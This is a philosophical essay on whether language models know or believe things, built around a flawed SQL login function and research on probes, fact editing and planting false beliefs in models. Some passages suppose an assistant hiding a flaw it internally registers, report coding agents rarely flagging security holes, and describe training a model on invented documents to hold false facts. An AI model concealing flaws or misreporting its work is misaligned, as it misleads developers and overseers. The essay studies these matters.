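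Knowing which words are likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Shanahan calls confusing the two a category mistake. Someone who knows that "little" follows "twinkle twinkle" does not know "that twinkle twinkle little", which states no fact. A bare model may contain knowledge, as an encyclopedia does, but nobody means it literally when they say that Wikipedia knows where Burundi is.

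Describing the operation doesn't settle what the model's internal mechanisms are like, which was the point of Millière and Buckner's comparison with the piano. The model might process Armstrong and Frodo quite differently before making its prediction. Shanahan goes further and claims that no mechanism inside a bare model can be sensitive to the truth of the words it predicts. Some of the evidence against this comes from a paper he later co-wrote, *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026). They looked for a direction in the activations of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, that would separate true answers from false ones. The direction they found also worked for basic science questions that they hadn't used to find it.

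A model could acquire this sensitivity from text alone, because true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements. It still could not check a claim against the world, which is more important to Shanahan's argument. He holds that a system can have beliefs about the world only if it can revise them in light of evidence from the world.

Shanahan openly allows that larger systems may meet this requirement. A system that consults outside sources, processes images or controls a robot is a better candidate for belief than the language model alone, but none of the systems of the time were convincing. In SayCan, for example, a language model suggested steps such as finding a sponge, and a separate module used the robot's sensors to judge which steps were possible. Its small repertoire fell far short of what people do with language.

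Current coding agents can do far more, including some of the checking that Shanahan asks for. An agent that has called the login function safe can attack it, see the attack succeed and withdraw its verdict. Shanahan hesitates to use the word "belief" even for such systems, because they didn't learn language by living among other speakers, as people do. But this hesitation is much weaker than the objection to the bare model, which cannot run the attack at all.

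### Words without intentions

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that a model that outputs "This function is unsafe" hasn't said anything, true or false. Its premises are that an expression has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if it is produced with certain intentions, and that language models don't have the right kind of intentions.

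They support the first premise with an example of an ambiguous word. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a small flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and naturally assumes she means that. Most people would still judge her statement false. Her intention fixed what "bat" meant, although her listeners had good reason to interpret it differently.

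Hattangadi and Schoubye then extend the point to words in general. Sounds and marks have meaning only through conventions, which differ between communities. "Boot" means footwear in Canada but can also mean part of a car in Britain, and the speaker's intention helps decide which convention applies. The word "safe" in the verdict on the login function has the same problem. It might mean safe from attackers, safe from crashes or safe to delete, and if the word was produced without any intention, nothing determines which meaning it has.

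They support the second premise partly by arguing that models learn from text alone and so have no information about the things that words refer to. This argument is less convincing for code than for bats, because `name` and `password` in the login function stand for pieces of text, and the code that handles them is in the prompt. Many current models also process images.

There is also some evidence that models plan. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked Claude for a line that rhymed with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". An internal feature for "rabbit" became active before Claude began the new line, and it influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. Beckmann and Butlin think the feature does much of what an intention does. But a plan to end a line with the word "rabbit" isn't yet an intention to refer to rabbits, and the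 argument about meaning concerns reference.

Even if the argument succeeds, it applies more clearly to the model's sentences than to its code. A database that treats everything after two hyphens as a comment does so whatever the author of the command intended. The login function therefore has a definite flaw that doesn't depend on anyone's intentions.

Even if a language model's output were meaningless, the model could still know things, as dogs and babies do without producing meaningful sentences. But we would lose the most obvious evidence that it does, because a meaningless string doesn't express a belief. Hattangadi and Schoubye accept that people can still acquire knowledge from such strings. A developer could learn about the flaw from the output "unsafe", just as a driver learns from a warning light that the oil is low.

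### Starting from what models do

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend the opposite extreme, that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent. They start from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France and answers it. They then argue that answering a question requires understanding, understanding requires beliefs, and so on, until they have attributed a full set of mental states to ChatGPT.

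They think that many sceptics commit one of two fallacies. The first, much like the Redescription Fallacy, is to move from "a model predicts text" to "a model *just* predicts text". The second is to infer from bizarre mistakes that a model has no mind at all. Children invent things, ignore questions and burst into tears because of an imaginary friend, and nobody concludes that they have no beliefs. Likewise, GPT-4's trouble with spheres and cubes doesn't show that it had no beliefs about balls and boxes.

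Other sceptics argue that models lack something that knowledge requires. *The Epistemological AI Turn* (Krzanowski and Lipińska, 2026), for example, argues that language models lack belief, justification and the ability to evaluate truth. Cappelen and Dever call this kind of argument a game of lacks, and one of their replies is to reverse it. The sceptic reasons that knowledge requires justification and models have none, so they know nothing. Someone who starts from the premise that models know things can use the same requirement to conclude that they have justification. Both arguments are valid, so the choice between them depends on whether we are more confident that models know things or that they lack justification.

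Cappelen and Dever also answer the objection directly, by saying that models have evidence that justifies their beliefs. In the login function example, the evidence is the code in the prompt, including the line that pastes the visitor's text into the command. The model may not have based its verdict on that line, but researchers can investigate this by changing the line and asking again. The objection that models lack knowledge because they lack justification is therefore weak against models in general, though it may be correct about a particular answer that a model guessed.

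The starting observations are more questionable. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a program that picked out keywords and turned people's statements back into questions. Some of its users felt that it understood them. Observers can be wrong about whether a program understands, and with ELIZA they could find out by talking to it for longer or looking at how it worked. Cappelen and Dever can accept the first method, but they reject the second for language models, arguing that research on a model's internal mechanisms cannot help us discover its mental states. They therefore have little to say about a model whose verdict conflicts with its activations.

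The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a more disciplined way to start from behaviour, which he called the intentional stance. We treat a system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. People do this when they expect a chess program to move its queen because the queen is under attack. Shanahan treats such talk as convenient shorthand, as when someone says that a phone thinks it is in the car park. In "True Believers" (1981), Dennett made the stronger claim that a system really is a believer if this strategy predicts its behaviour reliably and in rich detail, and that there is no deeper fact about whether it believes.

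On this view, a coding agent has a better claim to beliefs than a phone does. Someone who assumes that the agent wants the tests to pass and believes the bug is in the login file can often predict which file it will open next, which nobody could do from its billions of weights. Its treatment of security holes is harder to interpret. An agent that believed the function was unsafe and wanted the website to be secure would report the flaw, but the agents that Sun and colleagues tested rarely did. Either they didn't believe the function was unsafe when they handed over the code, or they did and wanted only to finish the task. The two interpretations lead to different predictions. A reminder that security matters should be enough to make an agent report a flaw it already believes is there, while an agent that hasn't noticed the flaw would first have to look at the code again.

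### Which subject?

Anyone taking the intentional stance has to decide which system to take it towards. Shanahan's bare model is a set of weights together with a method for using them. Cappelen and Dever write about ChatGPT, a product that may use several models. The arguments so far could therefore be partly about different systems.

The weights are the simplest candidate, but the same weights can produce a helpful assistant in one conversation and a villain in another. At most, they could have general knowledge, such as that pasting in a visitor's text allows injection. They couldn't know that *this* login function is unsafe, because they don't change during a conversation and are the same whether the model is processing the flawed version or the repaired one.

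The hardware isn't a good candidate either. A single conversation may run on servers in different cities, and one server may handle many conversations at once. Philosophers have therefore turned to the virtual instance, the model as it runs in one conversation, wherever the computing takes place. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers prefers the thread, which continues for the whole conversation even if the company switches to another model partway through. He credits threads with "quasi-beliefs", a term that leaves open whether these are genuine beliefs.

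Another possibility is the persona, the character that the model speaks as. Beckmann and Butlin consider two versions. In one, a subject is a single persona within one conversation. In the other, it is the set of mechanisms in a model that produce a given persona, in whichever conversation that persona appears. They regard these two and the virtual instance as the strongest candidates. The candidates give different answers about when a subject continues:

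| Candidate | New conversation, same model | Same conversation, new model | Same conversation, new persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Same subject | New subject | Same subject |
| Virtual instance | New subject | New subject | Same subject |
| Thread | New subject | Same subject | Same subject |
| Persona in one conversation | New subject | New subject | New subject |
| Persona across conversations | Same subject if the persona is the same | New subject | New subject |

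The differences matter when someone uses a review as evidence about the writer. Suppose a developer gets the login function in one conversation, then asks the same model to review it in a new one, and the model names the flaw. If the subject is the weights, the same subject wrote the function and found the flaw. If the subject is the virtual instance or the thread, the reviewer is a different subject from the writer, like a colleague with the same training. In that case, the review shows that the writer could have found the flaw, but not that it had found it.

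Jonathan Birch doubts that any subject lasts for a whole conversation with a language model. The model computes each token in a separate run, and Birch thinks the transcript and the shared weights connect these runs too loosely to make them parts of one mind. On this view, the lasting partner users seem to be talking to is an illusion. Keeling and Street (2026) call this view illusionism and argue against it.

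Beckmann and Butlin reply that the runs also share internal results. When a model produces a token, it draws on stored activations from all earlier positions, and the plan to end a line with "rabbit" can persist this way. In a small experiment, they took a conversation in which the model Qwen 3 32B had drifted into the role of a conscious being. Asked who it was, it answered "ghost in the machine" ten times out of ten. After they altered only the stored activations from its earlier turns, it answered "language model" ten times out of ten. The transcript was the same in both conditions, so it can't be the only thing that connects one run to the next.

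The subject that knows could also include the agent's tools. Suppose a coding agent runs a security scanner, and the scanner writes "SQL injection" to a log that the model never opens. The system as a whole contains the information, and people might say that it knew, as they say that a company knew about a defect because one department had filed a report. But the log won't affect what the agent does until the model reads it, so a developer predicting the agent's next answer should not count the log's contents as something the agent knows.

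### When the network and the persona disagree

Suppose a developer asks an assistant whether the login function is safe. A probe shows that the activations carry the signal typical of flawed code, but the assistant answers that it is safe.

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) recommend describing chatbots as playing roles, including when they seem to deceive people. An actor playing a trusting king knows the wine in the play is poisoned, although the king doesn't. If the network is like the actor and the assistant is like the king, the network knows about the flaw and the assistant sincerely believes the code is safe.

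But an actor can also tell his friends offstage how the play ends. The network only ever speaks as one character or another, so it can never say in its own voice that the function is unsafe. We could credit it with knowledge only if we found that the signal affects something else. For example, the assistant might call the function safe but add an unrequested filter for quotation marks, or avoid using the function in the rest of the project. The virtual instance would then be acting on the information while denying it, which looks like concealment. If the signal affects nothing, the instance is like the patient whose blood carries information about an infection, and neither the network nor the persona knows about the flaw.

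The assistant may also differ from a character in a play. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* discusses a debate about whether a model's assistant is any different from its portrayal of John F. Kennedy. A model can be mistaken about what Kennedy knew because there was a real Kennedy, but the assistant has no original outside the model. If the network represents the flaw and uses that information, it is hard to say what would make it true that the assistant is unaware of the flaw.

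The case also assumes that the network's signal stays the same while the persona talks, but the signal can change. Lampinen and colleagues replayed conversations to Gemma 3 in which a model gradually came to claim that it was conscious, or that it was a god. They scored answers using the direction that separated true answers from false ones, after checking that it still worked when a prompt told the model to answer everything with the opposite of the truth. By the end of the conversations, true answers about the topic discussed scored as false, and false ones as true. Scores for answers to general science questions hardly changed. A story that the prompt clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker effect.

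Lampinen and colleagues didn't study code. But if security works the same way, an assistant that has defended the login function over a long conversation might end up with activations like those for safe code. The network's activations would then no longer conflict with the persona's claim that the function is safe, even though the function would still be just as unsafe.

How easily this happens seems to depend on how the model acquired the persona. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) examined versions of Llama 3.3 70B fine-tuned to speak as 15 historical figures. The models defended the beliefs of their figures' eras in only 14% of cases and reasoned consistently from them in 35%, so the roles were fairly shallow. Fine-tuning that gives a model a broadly malicious persona shifted its internal representations of truth much further. Merely telling an assistant to play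 a carefree programmer may therefore leave its signal for flawed code intact, and a probe could still reveal a flaw that the assistant denies. After deeper retraining, the probe and the assistant might both be wrong.

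## Stored information, tacit knowledge and belief

A stump with twenty rings carries the information that the tree was twenty years old. A forester can learn the tree's age by counting the rings, but nobody supposes that the tree knew it. Dretske, in *Epistemology and Information*, uses the rings to explain what information is. Information exists whether or not anyone uses it, whereas knowledge needs a knower. Information also has to be true. The sentence "Pigs can fly" is meaningful but false, so nothing can carry the information that pigs can fly.

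A model's activations may carry the information that the login function is unsafe, much as a tree's rings carry information about its age. The activations must meet some further condition before the model counts as knowing, or even believing, that the function is unsafe.

### How little it takes to carry information

The *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), Dretske's summary of an earlier book, gives an exact definition. A signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* when

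P(*s* is *F*, given *r* and *k*) = 1, and P(*s* is *F*, given *k* alone) < 1

where *k* is whatever the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if its reading leaves no chance that the tank is empty.

One reason for requiring certainty is that anything less doesn't seem to give knowledge. Someone who draws a ball without looking from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones doesn't know that it is red. Another reason is that information should survive being passed on. If 90% were enough, a chain of two links at 91% each could leave the receiver with only 83%, so the information would be lost even though each link met the threshold.

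On this definition, the text of the login function carries the information that the function is open to injection, provided the receiver already knows that no other file filters the input. A model begins by converting each token into a list of numbers, without losing any information. The activations as a whole therefore carry the information before any further processing, so carrying it is far too easy to count as knowing. The single direction that Melo and colleagues found in the activations falls short of the certainty the definition requires, because it ranked some pairs of programs the wrong way round.

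For Dretske, knowledge is belief produced by information. An internal structure becomes a belief through its history, when learning gives it the job of carrying a certain kind of information. If it then does that job badly, the result is a false belief. Training might give a pattern of activations such a job by strengthening it *because* it indicated flawed code. A pattern that merely accompanies flawed code, perhaps because the flawed functions in the sample are shorter, would not qualify, though a probe might read it equally well.

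Dretske doubted that computers care about the difference between truth and falsehood. On his view, a computer will store, retrieve and use "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is the capital of Italy" in exactly the same way. This is true of a database, but experiments are needed to find out whether it is true of a language model.

### Rules that nobody wrote down

English speakers say "big red bus" rather than "red big bus", but few can state the rule. Noam Chomsky attributed such abilities to speakers' tacit knowledge of their grammar. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, applies the philosopher Martin Davies's 1990 version of this idea, which he developed for neural networks.

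The account has three grades, which can be illustrated with the rule that a function is unsafe if it pastes a visitor's text into an SQL command. A system *conforms* to the rule if its verdicts agree with it, whatever goes on inside. It represents the rule *explicitly* if it consults a store that contains the rule. Cyc, a hand-built collection of common-sense knowledge from the 1980s, represents its rules this way. In between, a system knows the rule *tacitly* if the rule isn't written down anywhere in it but is built into the internal structure that causes its verdicts.

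Conforming to a rule shows little about a system, because any behaviour fits many rules. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly might conform to "pointy ears mean a cat" and equally to "slit pupils mean a cat". The philosopher W. V. Quine objected to Chomsky that if several sets of rules fit everything a speaker says, and she has none of them written down, it is unclear what makes one of them the set she follows.

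Davies answered by looking at causes. Budding explains Davies's three constraints with a small imaginary network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin".

1. **Semantic description.** The inputs and outputs must stand for something. "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "Paris" do.
2. **Causal systematicity.** Where several inputs and outputs share a pattern in their meaning, one internal mechanism must produce them all. Every question about where the Eiffel Tower is should reach "Paris" by way of the same part of the network, which Davies calls a causal common factor.
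3. **Syntactic structure.** Inputs with related meanings must share some physical property that sends them into that mechanism. Grammar has nothing to do with it, despite the name.

A network that had memorised every sentence separately would give the same answers but fail the second constraint. Behaviour may not reveal the difference, but an experimenter can detect it by altering what the network stores. Altering the common factor changes every answer about the Eiffel Tower, whereas altering one memorised sentence changes only one answer. An experimenter can therefore check the answer to Quine's question.

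Davies thought neural networks fail the third constraint. A traditional program uses the same symbol for coffee wherever it occurs, but a network's activations for "coffee" differ between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". The two phrases may therefore have no shared property that would cause the same mechanism to process both.

Budding replies that the constraint is stricter than necessary. Current language models are transformers, which compute their activations in a series of steps called layers. Before the first layer, each token gets a list of numbers called its embedding, and words with similar meanings get similar embeddings. Budding argues that related inputs only need to land near each other, because the network can then process them in similar ways.

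The reply could be stronger for a repeated word, because a model may start from the same embedding each time. GPT-2, for instance, always starts from the same embedding for "coffee" and adds a second list of numbers for its position in the text, before context comes in. But closeness between embeddings is a poor guide for anything more complicated than a word. The flawed login function and the repaired one share almost all their tokens, so they start out close together, and the rule about injection has to separate them. It also has to group the flawed function with a version written with f-strings, which looks different. If a model has a common factor for injection, its later layers must have constructed it, and we can't tell from the embeddings whether they did. Most of the argument therefore depends on causal systematicity, for which Budding relies on experiments that rewrite facts inside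 a model.

### Moving the Space Needle to Paris

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where GPT-2 XL and GPT-J store facts, such as the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle. Both models are very small by today's standards.

They first ran the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its activations. Then they added random noise to the words "Space Needle" and ran it again, and it usually stopped predicting "Seattle". They kept the noise but restored one recorded state at a time, measuring how much of the probability of "Seattle" returned. Over 1,000 facts, noise lowered the probability of the right answer in GPT-2 XL by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points.

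Each layer has a part that moves information between tokens and a part, the feed-forward block, that works on one token at a time. The feed-forward blocks seemed to matter most at this point. Meng and colleagues treated one of the tables of weights in such a block, *W*, as a memory. It takes in a list of numbers *k*, the key, which stands for the subject, and returns another list *v*, the value, which stands for what the model recalls about it. In symbols, *Wk* = *v*. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they proceed as follows:

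1. They run the model on the name "Space Needle" after various random openings and average the resulting activations. This gives the key, *k*\*.
2. They search for a value, *v*\*, that makes the model say "Paris" when it replaces the block's own output. The search also penalises changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the thing remains a tower.
3. They change the weights so that *k*\* now returns *v*\*:

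*W*′ = *W* + (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) *u*ᵀ / (*u*ᵀ*k*\*)

Here *u* is the key, corrected for the keys that appear in ordinary text. If we multiply *W*′ by *k*\*, the *u* terms cancel and leave *v*\*. For a key that is barely related to the Space Needle, *u*ᵀ*k* should be close to zero, so the block returns almost the same output as before. This is a rank-one change, and its form is so regular that *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) can use it to work out which layer someone has edited.

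The edits worked well by the standards of the time. After editing, GPT-J assigned the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 99.9% of cases, and in 99.1% when the question was reworded. For similar subjects that the edit should have left alone, it assigned the right answer the higher probability in 78.9% of cases, compared with 83.0% before. Ordinary fine-tuning on the new fact reduced this figure to 10.3%. The edits also affected longer texts. After an edit that changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had worked with a fellow physician, Joseph Lister, and was known for inventing the first vaccine. It still wrongly described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as an astronomer, as it had before the edit.

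A change in one place altered the answers about one subject, across different wordings, and mostly left other subjects alone, which is how Budding thinks a causal common factor should behave. She calls the evidence preliminary, and there is reason for even more caution because the reworded questions always kept the subject's exact name, and the edit works through that name. A mechanism that followed the meaning would also have to respond to descriptions of the subject, such as "the tower that Seattle built for the 1962 World's Fair".

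Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) reported a more damaging result in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. If an edit works by overwriting a stored fact, it should work best in the layer where the fact is stored. They traced where each of 652 facts seemed to be stored in GPT-J, then tried editing each fact at different layers. At layer 6, the usual choice for this model, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing had placed there (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the tracing results were hardly related to editing success. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Except at the last layer, edits achieved on average over 96% of the largest possible change, wherever the fact seemed to be.

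Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what the other layers have gathered, so that many layers *could* store a given fact although only some do. If so, a successful edit is weak evidence of how the model held the original fact, because the edit could work even in a layer that didn't store it. The experiments show that the layers after an edit respond to the new value in much the same way across many sentences, so part of the processing is shared. However, the experiments don't show that one mechanism produced the original answers.

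The finding concerns short factual sentences in two small models and may not hold for larger ones. Researchers who only want to change a fact can do so without knowing where it is stored. *CounterMoral* (2026), which edits moral judgements, uses the default layer and skips the tracing.

### Cut off from everything else

Even if a model has a common factor for injection that meets all of Davies's constraints, that factor might be too isolated to count as a belief. Stephen Stich argued for a distinction between beliefs and such isolated states in a 1978 paper, "Beliefs and Subdoxastic States". Imagine a linguist who believes that if English has a certain rule, Chomsky's theory is wrong. Her own brain applies that rule whenever she speaks. If she also believed that English has the rule, she could conclude that the theory is wrong. She can't, because the rule is available to her only for producing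 and understanding sentences. Stich called such states subdoxastic, meaning below the level of belief. People can't normally report them, and they don't combine with the rest of what a person thinks.

Gareth Evans made a similar point by comparing a rat that avoids a food because it once fell ill from it with a person who believes the food is poisonous. The rat's state leads it only to avoid the food, while the person can use the belief for any number of purposes, such as avoiding the food, locking it away from children or serving it to an enemy. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Evans added a condition on thought in general, which philosophers call the generality constraint. Anyone who can think that *a* is *F* must also be able to think that *a* is *G*, for every other property *G* they have an idea of, and that *b* is *F*, for every other thing *b* they can think about. For example,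 someone who can think that John is happy and that Harry is sad can also think that John is sad.

A model that believes the login function is unsafe would then also have to be able to represent the login function as slow and the upload form as unsafe. It would also have to draw conclusions from its belief. If told that the company never releases unsafe code, it should infer that the company won't release the login function. A state that only raises the probability of the word "insecure" would be more like the linguist's rule.

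Editing one fact in a model can leave closely related facts unchanged. Meng and colleagues report that their edits work in only one direction. The model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. Nobody who understood the two sentences could believe one and not the other. Fierro and colleagues describe how other researchers now also check the consequences of an edit. For example, if an edit changes the footballer Lionel Messi's team, the league he plays in and the country he lives in may have to change too.

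Budding knows these objections and sets them aside, using "tacit knowledge" for a structure that explains behaviour, without claiming that the structure is a belief. This use of the term is reasonable, but it means that a model could have tacit knowledge of the rule about injection and still not know, in the ordinary sense, that the login function breaks it.

### Four conditions for belief

Even a state that represents the world and combines freely with others may not be a belief, since people also use such states to suppose, imagine and guess what someone else would say. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that beliefs differ because they are meant to be true, so a false belief is defective. A supposition made for the sake of argument can be false without being defective. When a model represents the login function as unsafe, it may only be predicting what a cautious reviewer would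 write next.

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions for telling whether a representation is belief-like. They look inside the model because the usual ways of finding out what people believe don't work on it. For example, an economist can learn whether a person expects rain by letting her choose between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it doesn't, but a model can't receive the money.

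| Condition | What it requires | With the login function |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The readings are mostly true, on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs | Textbook cases of injection read as unsafe and their repaired versions as safe |
| Coherence | The readings fit together across rewordings, negations and combinations | "The function is safe" and "The function is not safe" get opposite readings |
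| Uniformity | The same way of reading works for different subjects | A method developed on database code also works on file uploads, and on geography |
| Use | The model relies on the representation, in a way suited to belief, to produce its output | Changing the representation changes the verdict |

All four come in degrees, and none is enough alone. *The internal state of an LLM knows when it's lying* relied on accuracy. Its probes did well on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France", but its data contained no negations. Herrmann and Levinstein trained the probes on some negated sentences, then tested them on others, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Accuracy on common facts still fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, so the probes had not been tracking truth.

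Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model should accept that it is either even or odd. But many things besides truth are coherent. Herrmann and Levinstein give several examples, including what most people in the West believe. For code, a probe might pick up "a typical reviewer would complain about this" instead of whether the code is unsafe. The two nearly always match, but they differ in the cases where a good reviewer is most useful.

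Herrmann and Levinstein admit that they require uniformity partly for researchers' convenience. A model might track truth differently for each subject, and its beliefs would then be hard to read. There was already some evidence of this when they wrote, since the direction for truth seemed to differ between affirmative and negative statements about cities. They left open whether a model's beliefs must also be stable over time. This question became more pressing when Lampinen and colleagues replayed conversations to models and found that the readings for true and false answers swapped as the conversation went on.

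To show that a model uses a representation as a belief, researchers have to show that changing it affects behaviour as a change of belief would. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, the model should start recommending the newspaper. But behaviour also depends on goals. An honest agent and one that wanted to hide a flaw from a reviewer would both need an accurate belief about the flaw, but only the honest one would report it.

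Herrmann and Levinstein don't claim that any model meets the four conditions. They say that if none does, talking about models' beliefs probably won't help much.

### Planting a false belief

The most thorough attempt so far to apply conditions like these is *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025), which cites Herrmann and Levinstein among its influences. The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, 24 false facts and tested how deeply it believed them. Some were plausible reports of recent events and others were absurd, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square.

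They compared three methods. The first was an instruction at the start of the conversation, written to be as convincing as possible. The second was a newer technique from the same family as Meng's edits. The third was further training on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other documents written as if the false fact were true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

One false fact was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual figure is 350°F. Besides asking about cakes, the researchers had the model write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate what a bakery spends on equipment maintenance, which depends on how hot the ovens run. These tasks test for the kind of connection that Stich's linguist lacks, and the edited models mostly failed them. Models that had received the instruction or the documents usually passed, and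 the false law of gravity even affected one model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

The researchers then pressured the models by telling them that they had just been trained on a falsehood and should answer from first principles, and by having a second model argue with them over four turns. The models that had only received an instruction often gave up the false fact, as a person who was playing along might. Those trained on documents mostly kept it and often tried to persuade the other model of it. In a separate test with Qwen 3 32B, giving the model more time to reason made hardly any difference.

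The absurd facts held up less well. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that contained it. This looks like a state that serves some projects and not others. Dretske's remark about computers also doesn't apply to these models, because they did not treat every stored sentence alike. What they had already learned about physics interfered with the new claim.

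The comparison is a little unfair to editing, which suits single sentences. Slocum and colleagues had to split each invented story into one-line edits, while the document method used 40,000 texts. Even so, the results suggest that a model can hold a false claim in a way that meets much of what Stich and Evans require, and that changing a few weights is not enough to make it do so. The results don't show how much of what a model learned in its original training it holds that way.

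### What a probe reads and what a model uses

Slocum and colleagues also planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model and trained probes on its activations to tell true statements from false. They always tested the probes on a topic left out of the probes' training. The probes identified most of the planted falsehoods, but they missed all of the most plausible ones, which were about events after the model's original training, and three of the five about slightly earlier events.

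Slocum and colleagues warn against concluding that the model secretly disbelieved the falsehoods that the probes caught. The invented documents contained more words for surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have detected a trace of that difference. The model could carry such a trace without ever using it to decide what is true.

A probe's success shows only that information is readable. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to interfere.

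One way to test this is steering, which pushes the model's activations along the probe's direction. If the push changes the model's verdict on the login function, the later layers must respond to that direction. But a hard enough push may override whatever the model would normally have relied on. A fairer test pushes no further than the usual distance between the activations for a flawed function and those for its repaired version.

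Deletion works the other way round. Researchers remove the information and see what the model can no longer do. If *u* is the direction, scaled to length 1, they replace the activations *a* with

*a*′ = *a* − (*a* · *u*) *u*

The term *a* · *u* measures how far the activations lie along the direction *u*. After *u* is removed, this term is zero for every input, so nothing can be read from that direction. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues tried a more thorough version of this on BERT, an early language model, removing grammatical information such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. They found that how well a probe could read a property did not predict how much removing it worsened the model's predictions.

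Deleting a direction can also give misleading results. If the model still detects the flaw afterwards, it may never have used that direction, or it may have a second copy of the information elsewhere, since networks often do the same job in several places. If it no longer detects the flaw, the deletion may have damaged the model more generally, so researchers should also delete a few random directions and check that this does less harm.

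A model may also use information for one task and not for another. Deleting the direction might ruin a model's reviews of database code but have no effect on the code it writes. The model would then be using the information when it reviews the login function but not when it writes one, so testing only one task could lead to the wrong conclusion about the other.

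## Recognising a feature without understanding it

An airport sniffer dog sits down beside a suitcase that contains explosives and ignores the others. It does not understand what an explosion is or why its handler wants to prevent one. A chemist who could explain why the substance explodes would walk past the suitcase without noticing the explosives.

The dog has recognition, meaning that it reliably responds differently to things that have a feature and things that lack it. The chemist has understanding, because she knows why the substance explodes and could say what would make it harmless. Both recognition and understanding can reasonably be called "knowledge". *Epistemology* (2005), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that the Greek word *episteme*, the root of "epistemology", can mean either "knowledge" or "understanding".

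A model that is nearly always right about whether a login function is safe might be like the dog. If it is, whether it can still know that a function is unsafe depends on which of the things the dog lacks are necessary for knowledge. Several famous cases help to separate these things.

### Chicken sexers

Egg producers have no use for male chicks, so hatcheries employ people to sort the chicks soon after they hatch, when the sexes look almost identical. According to Pacific Standard's *The Lucrative Art of Chicken Sexing* (2018), a good sexer sorts a thousand chicks an hour with 98% accuracy. Philosophers like to tell a version of this story in which the sexers have no idea how they do it, and beginners learn by guessing beside an expert who tells them only whether they are right.

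Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, shows that about half of this is true. Farmers handled chicks for thousands of years without learning to tell the sexes apart. This became possible in the 1920s, when someone found visible differences between them. A Japanese school then taught these differences in two-year courses, where instructors pointed out the cues and discussed rare cases. The basic cue is quite easy to teach. In 1987, Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar told novices where to look and which shapes to compare, and the novices' accuracy on 18 photographs rose from slightly above chance to about the level of a group of experts.

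Experts working at full speed often can't say what they based a particular judgement on. "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel," one of them told a colleague. Horsey thinks this is ordinary, since nobody can list the features by which they recognise a chair or a tiger either. Skilled readers can also be unaware of how they recognise words. When experimenters asked people whether a word named a flower and then showed them "rows", which sounds like "rose", they often said yes. They must have been converting the letters into sounds, although skilled readers feel that they take in whole words at a glance.

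A reliabilist would say that the sexer knows the chick is male. Most critics of reliabilism can agree, because the sexer has seen her results and so has good reason to trust her judgement. So people can know something without being able to say how they recognised it. But the sexer does understand *what* she has recognised. She knows that a male chick will grow into a cockerel and never lay an egg. The philosopher Robert Brandom contrasts people like her with a parrot that has learned to squawk "red" at red things but draws no conclusions from it.

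A model that can't identify which part of the login function led to its verdict is no worse off than the sexer. If it also knew nothing about what an attacker could do with the function, it would be more like the parrot.

### Truetemp and Norman

In 1973 David Armstrong compared a belief that reliably indicates the truth to a thermometer that reliably indicates the temperature, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. In Keith Lehrer's *Theory of Knowledge* (1990), a surgeon secretly implants a tiny thermometer in Mr Truetemp's head. The device gives him accurate thoughts about the temperature. He thinks it is 104 degrees, and it is, but he has never checked his thoughts against an ordinary thermometer or wondered where they come from. Lehrer concludes that he doesn't know the temperature, because he has no idea that such thoughts are nearly always correct.

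Norman, BonJour's reliable clairvoyant, is in the same position with his belief that the President is in New York. Both men know on a simple reliabilist theory, and also on Nozick's theory, as long as their beliefs would have changed with the facts. BonJour and Lehrer hold that neither man knows, and many people share that intuition.

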